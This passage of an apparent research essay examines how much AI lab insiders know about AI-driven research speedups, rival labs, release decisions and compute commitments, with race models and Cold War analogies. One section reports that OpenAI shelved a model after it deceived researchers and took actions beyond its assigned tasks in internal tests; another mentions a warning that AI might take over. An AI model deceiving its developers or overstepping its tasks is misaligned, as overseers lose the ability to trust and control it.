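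Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. That is a strong response to a figure that depends on a guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused half, the speedup due to AI would be about 1.45, and the August forecasts would look less mistaken. The group could also have reached a similar date from a graph Anthropic had published of how far AI had automated its research tasks. Extending that graph put the Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027.

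Other well-informed people were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Davidson, who shortened his timelines, also took the result as evidence against economists who argue that a shortage of compute for experiments would keep extra research labour from achieving much. In his view, Anthropic had already doubled its pace through extra labour without yet hitting that limit.

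It's harder to say how much access contributed to the other revisions that month. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, moved from expecting superintelligence in roughly a decade to expecting it by 2030. He cites METR, but he had been changing his mind for three months, largely because he saw AI improve at tasks with checkable answers, which anyone could have seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects further revisions, including a warning from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and also covers the many people who remained sceptical.

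### Had insiders already said it?

Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by METR's findings, but he was surprised that other people were. People with inside information, he writes, "were already shouting from the rooftops" that timelines were short. Much evidence supports this. In May, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the essay argues from public information. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors was driving progress, and asked the industry to slow down. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5.

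Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as they once had. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. From that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated in July that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output under several standard economic models, though others at METR disagreed.

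Outsiders also doubted a bolder claim. Anthropic had published an estimate that Mythos made its employees about four times as productive, and said this fitted its own experience. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. The rest of the title says that believing the 4x figure would mean radically shorter timelines.

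Cotra's post explains how such claims relate to the overall pace of progress. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Extra research labour speeds up only the second of these. Even there it helps less than one might expect, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and treats labour and experimental compute as about equally important. Speeding up labour fourfold then only doubles the rate at which researchers find improvements. If s is the share of earlier progress that came from growth in training compute, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, this gives:

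overall speedup = s + (1 − s) × √(labour speedup)

Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the rate of overall progress, which corresponds to s between a third and a half. We can use this range to derive a prediction from each published claim about labour.

| Claim about labour at Anthropic | Labour speedup | Implied overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
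| Kwa's lower bound, July 2026 | 2 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Anthropic's figure for Mythos | 4 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Polls of Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

Greenblatt's expectation of 1.15 to 1.3 is about what Kwa's lower bound would imply. An outsider who had believed Anthropic's figure for Mythos could have predicted 1.5 to 1.7, quite close to what METR found. The predictions are somewhat too high because they don't account for good ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that doubling progress would now take a labour speedup of around 10, not far from the 12 in the polls. That agreement deserves little weight, because staff voted in the polls with emoji reactions on Slack and METR treated the results as very loose evidence.

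Mowshowitz is largely right that the information was available, but outsiders had reasons not to believe it. The figures came from a company describing its own product. METR's report made a similar figure more credible because it came from outside the company. Insiders also hadn't said quite what the AI Futures Project now says. Clark's forecast ran to the end of 2028 and didn't require the milestone to come in 2027.

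The redactions limit how much METR can tell outsiders, since they cover most of its key evidence. METR could describe some of the missing material only in general terms, as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The public got no forecasts for coming models. METR says it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but outsiders have little way to check this. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises a company's redactions. That gives it some reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic, though it disclosed the redactions prominently and said that the public report had understated the acceleration.

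METR's researchers, who had seen the evidence, were as unsure how to read it as Anthropic's were, and disagreed among themselves. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

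## Do insiders know how close the race is?

Judging how close a race is requires knowing where both competitors stand, but most of an insider's private information is about their own lab. Suppose outsiders are typically wrong by 2 months about how advanced Lab A is and by 4 months about Lab B. If the two errors are independent, their estimate of the gap is typically off by √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 months. An employee of Lab A who knows its position exactly, but knows no more than outsiders about Lab B, is still typically off by 4 months, only about a tenth less than outsiders.

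Inside knowledge helps more when outsiders are mainly wrong about the insider's own lab. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 54 on a public index of model capability, one point more than Claude Opus 4.6 had scored in February. One outsider concluded that Chinese labs were less than two months behind, excluding Anthropic's Mythos model. But Anthropic apparently had Mythos internally by February, so its staff knew the real gap was larger, though they still had to guess what Moonshot hadn't released.

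### How staff learn about rivals

Staff learn about other labs from new colleagues, friends, products and leaks. A researcher who changes employers knows roughly what their old lab was working on, though confidentiality agreements limit what they can say, and their knowledge starts going out of date the day they leave. Gossip is more current, but a rumour of a competitor's breakthrough probably won't come with test scores. A released product is much better evidence, but outsiders can use it too, and it shows only what the rival had finished some time earlier.

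Companies also have records of how customers use their models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). Anthropic presumably based this at least partly on usage records that the public can't see. A lab can learn from such records that a competitor is copying its models, but not how good the competitor's own research is.

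### OpenAI and o1

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says a source he considered credible told him that when OpenAI released o1, its employees believed other top companies had already worked out similar methods for reinforcement learning and reasoning. The others were far behind, so releasing o1, which OpenAI had long kept secret, helped competitors much more than the company had expected.

OpenAI didn't explain how it had trained o1, so one reader asked what competitors could have learned from the release that they hadn't already heard through rumours. Greenblatt answered that people picked up a few useful hints by using the model, and that competitors hadn't tried very hard to copy the work earlier because they didn't know how good the results were. If he is right, competitors learned surprisingly little from the press reports and rumours before the release.

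This is weak evidence. Greenblatt was repeating what one unnamed person told him, and he didn't say whether the mistaken employees included the people who decided on the release. Buck Shlegeris and Anders had heard the same thing, but Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, so the reports may share a source. Other companies' reasoning models began to appear about two months after o1, as we'd expect whether competitors started copying it in September 2024 or were already halfway to building their own.

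Greenblatt thought that a false impression of competitors had also led either OpenAI or Google DeepMind to release something it would otherwise have held back. Together the stories make it plausible that lab employees can be badly wrong about their closest rivals, but they don't show how often this happens. Greenblatt had what he called a vague understanding that OpenAI's staff hadn't changed their views much afterwards.

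The mistake would be easy to make, because people who have worked on a method for a year may find it obvious and assume that other clever people have found it too. OpenAI was also hiding its own progress, so its staff couldn't infer much from competitors' silence.

### American staff and Chinese labs

US staff seem to have made the opposite mistake about Chinese labs. Buck and Anders write that DeepSeek v3, released in December 2024, was much better than most people seem to have expected, including employees of US AI companies. They don't say whom they asked or what those people had predicted. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off US technology stocks in early 2025. DeepSeek had published earlier models openly, so secrecy can't fully explain the surprise, and many people just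 weren't paying attention.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a Chinese lab came close to the best American models sooner than some insiders had expected. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that many observers, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, hadn't expected this for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027. Outside specialists could be wrong too. A week before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier," according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

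How wrong Amodei was depends on how good K3 is. Moonshot's own benchmarks put it among the top three models, and it came first in an independent ranking of front-end coding. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire reads their results as a gap of about six months and puts China 6–8 months behind overall. Amodei was badly wrong if Moonshot's figures are right, but he may have been roughly right if McGuire's are, because K3 would then have been about as good as American models from the start of the year.

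Staff at US labs made sensible judgments once they could see K3. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said it matched "the best public models from Q1 2026" in coding sessions, putting it about three and a half to six and a half months behind. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thought Chinese labs were starting to close the gap, but suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that somewhat weakened its wider abilities. Neither judgment required private information. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had already measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for two earlier Chinese models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

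Ball's estimate also isn't obviously better than outsiders' estimates. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Sullivan may have heard things the public hasn't, but anyone who had followed the tests of K3 could have reached the same number. These estimates compare public models, though. Insiders at American labs also know about their own unreleased models, which may be their main advantage in judging the gap with China.

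The labs might also know more about why Chinese models are good. The day Kimi K3 came out, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported Anthropic's warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, which would also suit it commercially. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, then said K3's results seemed impossible to explain through distillation alone. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* went further, arguing that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything. McGuire points to evidence for distillation, such as K3 often identifying itself as Claude, and to a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

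This disagreement affects forecasts because a lab that mostly copies will probably stay behind the models it copies, while one with excellent researchers might overtake them. A company that can see the copying in its own records may attribute too much of the other lab's progress to it and underrate that lab's researchers.

Even a good estimate may soon be out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that in April US government testers put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect. American insiders also have many labs to follow. Gul counts dozens of serious Chinese competitors, and the leader among them changed repeatedly in 2026.

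### The German bomb and the missile gap

When a rival's work is secret, a mistake about it can last for years. Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two cases in which very capable Americans believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had decided not to race.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd saw no reason to think Germany would lose its lead. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941. Eight months later, Hitler decided against one. Germany's armaments chief and its nuclear physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons.

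Manhattan Project scientists went on fearing a German bomb for more than two years. In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, learned from a British colleague that Germany had no bomb programme to deter. He resigned, the only scientist to do so, and officials threatened to deport him if he told the others why. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Einstein's remark, published in 1947, that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

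These scientists knew more about building a bomb than anyone else, but very little about what was happening in Germany. Still, Rotblat later recalled thinking that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, his fear of the Germans getting there first was groundless. An insider who knows how hard something was can use that to estimate a rival's progress. OpenAI's staff could perhaps have reasoned the same way about o1.

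The second case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written for the White House, claimed that America was falling behind in missiles. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and CIA were predicting in secret estimates that the Soviet Union would have several hundred missiles, perhaps as early as 1959, and thousands in the 1960s. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack, and didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because he doubted he would live to collect it.

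The Soviet Union had decided in 1958 against building a large missile force, and Khrushchev was bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Ellsberg, a new secret estimate in 1961 found four Soviet missiles at one site, when the United States had about forty.

In this case, access to secrets made people's judgments worse. Ellsberg later called his security clearances his "undoing", because the classified estimates had convinced him and his colleagues that the threat was real. Officials ignored dissent from the Army and Navy, and the corrected estimate was classified above Top Secret. Even people who saw it didn't stop the build-up. The United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

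Belfield leaves open whether people usually overestimate their rivals. He mentions that American officials made the opposite error when they expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. It took four years from the end of the war. A reader objected that he had chosen two cases that supported his view and ignored the contrary ones in his conclusions. Belfield replied that he meant the cases as cautionary tales and would like someone to study which error is more common. Another reader suspected hindsight bias, since a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Belfield agrees that the physicists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. Continuing after the German threat had gone is harder to justify.

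It's unclear whether AI makes such mistakes more or less likely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) warns that software is harder to verify than traditional weapons and that AI advances are relatively easy to fake. But AI companies keep releasing products that their rivals can test. OpenAI presumably discovered its mistake about o1 within months, and everyone could measure K3 within days. If companies stopped releasing their best models, their rivals would be in much the same position as the physicists at Los Alamos.

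### Why knowing more can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show that better information about rivals can make a race more dangerous.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each gets a capability at random, with every value between 0 and some maximum µ equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

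score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI. A safety level of 0.7 means a 70% chance that the AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster. As µ increases, the teams tend to differ more in capability and gain less by cutting safety.

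Armstrong and colleagues then find the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, under three conditions. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everyone's. With two teams and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody's known | Own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
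| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When µ = 2, a team that knows nothing thinks it has an even chance of winning. If it cuts safety by 0.01, it adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 2, and winning is worth at most 1, so it gains at most 0.005. Cutting safety therefore never leaves a team better off, and both teams choose full safety.

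When each team knows its own capability, a weak team knows it will probably lose unless it takes risks. At equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The stronger team always wins, so the winner takes very large risks only when both teams are weak.

If everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety depends on how close the second team is. At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from the leader's success, so it would give up all its safety to win. To stay ahead, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead in capability. In general,

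leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the risk of disaster is 10%. If each knows both capabilities, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.1, so the risk is 90%. But if the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.4, knowing both lowers the risk, because the leader learns that its rival is far behind and chooses full safety instead of 0.7.

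On average, close races do more harm, at least when µ and enmity are high. They are also more common than races between two weak teams. As µ grows, the chance of a close race falls in proportion to 1/µ, while the chance that both teams are weak falls faster, in proportion to 1/µ². Less hostile teams can benefit from openness. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the formulas give a 56% risk when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

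### Adding luck

In this model the team with the best score always wins. Real research depends partly on luck, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore turn the lead in score into a chance of winning, for two states racing to build a dangerous technology:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

They call m decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. When m is very high, their result for states that know each other's capabilities matches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

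They find that knowing nobody's capability is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own. But unless decisiveness is high, states are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, this second comparison reverses at m = 6. When luck matters a lot, a state that knows its rival is close gains little by cutting safety, so both become much more careful. States that know only their own capability respond less to the greater role of luck.

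Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an old one, and low when researchers have to search widely for something that works. So scaling up a familiar kind of model is probably a more decisive race than looking for a new method like the one behind o1. Labs that know exactly how close their rivals are may therefore be more dangerous in a race to scale than in a search for new methods.

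Companies that lose the race can also cause disasters, since several companies may deploy powerful models. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes races riskier, because each side's caution puts only itself at a disadvantage but also protects its rival. Their formula gives a safety level up to 45% lower than when only the winner's precautions count, if neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, both sides' precautions count equally, and enmity is 0.9.

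Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model's results with historical races. The United States sped up its satellite programme after Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are a weak test of it.

Both models leave out the kind of mistake that OpenAI reportedly made. Teams in the models may not know a rival's capability, but they know the true range it could fall in, so they aren't systematically wrong. Suppose a leader with an enmity of 1 is 1 unit ahead but believes its lead is only 0.1. Under the rule for known capabilities, with no luck involved, it chooses a safety of 0.1 and accepts a 90% risk of disaster in a race it could have won with full precautions. Learning the size of its lead would eliminate that risk. But if its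 rival were in fact only 0.1 behind, the leader would run the same 90% risk even with accurate information.

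## What do insiders know about their company's release decisions and compute plans?

If insiders have a large advantage on any strategic question, it should be on their own company's releases and compute plans, because people at the company decide both. Someone at OpenAI chooses what it will release next, though its employees can only guess at Google's plans. A company's leaders also have to approve spending billions of dollars on chips.

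Most staff hear a release date from a manager or a colleague, some time after an executive has set it. They may not hear why the executives chose that date, or that it has since changed. For them the plan is only evidence of what the company will do, and how reliable it is depends on how often the company sticks to its plans.

Suppose outsiders give a new model a 40% chance of coming out in October. An employee who knows that the company plans an October release, and that it meets two-thirds of its release dates, should say 67%. A colleague on the testing team who has just watched the model fail a safety test might say 10%. If the company then cancels the release, the first employee's forecast will have been less accurate than the outsiders' forecast.

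Some plans are also much easier to abandon than others. A company can call off a release in an afternoon, but a twenty-year electricity contract will bind it for decades. Inside knowledge of a compute contract may therefore stay useful for years, whereas a planned release date can become outdated overnight.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

Some OpenAI staff knew in advance that the company would launch ChatGPT in November 2022, though its board found out from Twitter. But the important news was the public's reaction. As Buck Shlegeris and Anders recall, it seems to have surprised even the people who built ChatGPT, as well as Shlegeris himself, who had already talked to chatbots built on similar models.

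The reaction mattered far beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits the launch with starting the AI investment boom, and notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. An employee who knew the launch date and had used the model for weeks could have forecast the release perfectly and still missed all of this, because OpenAI had no private information about how customers would respond until they started using the model.

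In September 2026 OpenAI insiders had private information about how an unreleased model behaved. The company had released GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a report in The Wall Street Journal. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

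OpenAI's safety explanation is fairly believable because the company had little to gain from the news that its latest model lied to its developers. Still, a company might prefer to blame safety when the real problem is a disappointing product.

For part of September, an employee who knew only the October plan would have predicted this release less accurately than a pessimistic outsider. How long that lasted depends on when the test results came in and how many people saw them, which OpenAI hasn't published. Predicting that GPT-6.1 Astra would be released was wrong, but anyone who used the October plan to predict when OpenAI would start selling a better Astra was only about a month off, because GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

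A plan not to release a model can mislead people too. Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos when it published the model's test results in 2026, but by August its released flagship was a later version, Mythos 5. Someone who accurately described the original plan could still have given a listener the wrong idea of what customers would be using by the summer.

### Betting on release dates

Prediction markets show how much this sort of knowledge can be worth. On a site such as Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Someone who knows the true chance is 90% can expect a profit of 50 cents on each 40-cent contract.

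At least one OpenAI employee seems to have used inside information to bet on prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a Wired report that OpenAI fired an employee after investigating their activity on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that this person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI hasn't named the employee or described the trades, so it's unclear whether they were bets on release dates.

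There is more evidence that someone was trading on release dates, though it doesn't show who. According to Ground News, 13 new Polymarket accounts bet a total of $309,486, or about $23,800 each, in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. At the prices in the example above, a $23,800 bet would have an expected profit of nearly $30,000, but these accounts may have bet at quite different prices. Unusual Whales, a company that tracks trading data, called the bets suspicious. It has flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events, according to the summary of the Wired report in Ben's Bites' *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket*.

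With 77 suspicious trades around one company, it would be surprising if none came from people with inside information. But new accounts and good timing don't prove that the traders worked at OpenAI. They may have been friends of employees, staff at a partner company or people who had picked up a rumour, and some were presumably just lucky.

OpenAI bans such trading, but Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that Polymarket and Kalshi courted people with inside information on the grounds that their bets add a "signal". This argument has some merit, because a large insider bet pushes up the price, and everyone watching the market learns that a release has become more likely. But if the browser trades are typical, the public gets this signal less than two days before the company announces the product.

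Without such trades, a market's odds on a company's plans can strongly favour the wrong outcome. On 6 September 2026 Polymarket gave Anthropic an 88.5% chance of listing its shares by the end of October, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic didn't list by then. It published its S-1 only on 26 October, and in mid-November it expected to start trading on the 19th. An event with an 88.5% chance fails to happen about one time in nine, so one miss doesn't show that the market was badly calibrated. But Anthropic's lawyers and finance staff must have realised well before the end of October that the company wouldn't list in time.

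### Compute, ordered years ahead

Frontier labs have to commit to compute long before they use it, because someone has to find land, connect it to the grid, put up the building and get a place in the queue for chips. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had to arrange capacity years before it knew how much revenue it would bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

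Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) finds that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. The company spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds that some of the capacity it has committed to will start only between 2028 and 2031.

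Someone who had read those contracts in the summer of 2026 therefore knew facts about 2028 that the public might not learn for years. Most employees don't know such facts. At Anthropic, the people who do are presumably Tom Brown, the co-founder and chief compute officer, a few other executives, and the finance and legal staff who work on the deals.

Some of the people who know most about a lab's compute plans work for its suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply Anthropic with compute, own part of it, buy its products and compete with it. Forlini quotes a warning in Anthropic's S-1 that these suppliers may "gain insight" into the company's business and compute needs, which could help them compete. A Google employee who negotiates cloud contracts may know more about how much compute Anthropic will have in 2028 than most Anthropic engineers do.

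Some contracts let insiders see less far ahead. Reflection AI, a start-up that hopes to reach the frontier, rents chips from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. From the contract, its staff can learn what compute the company should have next month but little about what it will have next year.

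Even people who know exactly what a company has ordered can misread what its leaders expect. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought too little capacity, customers could leave for competitors, but if it bought too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it. The company therefore planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible. Shops face a similar problem when they order stock. The textbook answer is to keep ordering until

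chance that demand is below the order = cost of one unit too few ÷ (cost of one too few + cost of one too many)

An order at the 10th percentile is right if buying one unit too many costs nine times as much as buying one too few, since 1 ÷ (1 + 9) is 10%. That ratio is plausible for a company that could go bankrupt by overbuying but can usually rent extra chips at short notice.

If Amodei's percentile was accurate, growth would exceed the plan nine times out of ten, and Anthropic would often need to find more compute at short notice. Anyone who treated its long-term orders as its forecast would have expected too little growth. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic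 gave this as one of two main reasons its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. The other was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### Counting chips from outside

A large data centre is hard to hide. The developer needs permits and a grid connection, and anyone can follow the construction in satellite photographs. Only a handful of companies make the chips, and most of them publish accounts. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate a lab's compute, but they have no equivalent evidence for its release dates.

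*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI estimates the compute of five AI developers. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. For OpenAI, it starts from the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity that the company said it used at the end of 2025, allowing for rounding and for uncertainty about what the figure includes. It then assumes that each year's new capacity contained the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, divides the power among them and adds up their performance. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

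Epoch AI also has a method based on spending:

chips = yearly spending ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

Anthropic, for example, was probably spending about $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. At $1.95 per chip-hour, that pays for about 209,000 H100-equivalents running all year. The same method puts OpenAI at 1.64 million at the end of 2025, only 6% below the estimate from electricity. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

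The close match for 2025 is encouraging, but both calculations start from numbers that came from inside the industry. OpenAI disclosed its own power capacity, and journalists reported its cloud spending. Epoch AI converted these figures into chip counts. Outsiders might have been much less accurate with only satellite photographs.

Outsiders have had to rely on a rival's figure for Anthropic's computing capacity. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI treats this figure with caution because OpenAI may be biased. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which suggests a much wider gap in capacity. The mismatch may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI did for Nvidia's.

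Epoch AI checked the memo against what it knew of Anthropic's suppliers. It estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s. Anthropic was also renting many chips elsewhere, so it plausibly had more than a million H100-equivalents in total. That is roughly what the memo's figure of 1.4 gigawatts implies, though it doesn't confirm the exact number.

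Google DeepMind's compute is harder to estimate. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with projects such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI can't tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI. Outsiders can count Google's chips fairly well, but only insiders know how Google divides them, or how other labs divide compute between research and customers. METR needed confidential compute figures before it could rule out growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's speedup.

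Suppliers' filings sometimes reveal a lab's plans before the lab does. When SpaceX filed to go public in 2026, it disclosed that Anthropic was renting compute from it for nearly $1.25 billion a month, or almost $45 billion over three years. Anthropic confirmed the figures to Techopedia. In July, *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors argued that the records of Anthropic's suppliers and investors already revealed much about its finances. Court testimony can also reveal a lab's plans. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That fits press reports, which put its 2025 cloud spending at $16.3 billion.

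### Outside figures and what Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's S-1 made it possible to check several figures that outsiders had been using. The first version came out on 26 October 2026, and an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results.

| Anthropic figure | Before disclosure | Disclosed | Earlier figure as a share of disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost, second quarter of 2026 | About $6 billion (May) | $5.6 billion | 107% |
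| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion (October) | $17.0 billion | 99% |
| Future commitments, mostly for compute | Over $180 billion (September) | $895.4 billion | About 20% |

The $6 billion figure comes from Epoch AI's May newsletter, which passed on a report that Anthropic would double its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter. The forecast was nearly right for second-quarter spending but too high for growth. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) calculates from the S-1 that compute and infrastructure cost 55% of revenue in the first half of the year, or about $9.0 billion. Subtracting the second quarter's $5.6 billion leaves $3.4 billion for the first, so spending rose by about two-thirds.

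The revenue figure is from Bloomberg, and Mowshowitz (2026) cited it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* before the amendment came out. Bloomberg's report was less accurate about profit. It gave an adjusted operating margin of 11%, but the margin in the amendment was 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

On 6 September, AllMind added up Anthropic's own announcements and counted over $180 billion of commitments. The disclosed total of $895.4 billion is higher partly because it includes contracts signed after September. But Global Data Center Hub counts $321.4 billion of leases that were already in place by the end of June. By that count, AllMind missed at least $140 billion of existing commitments, and probably much more, since the leases don't include Anthropic's cloud contracts.

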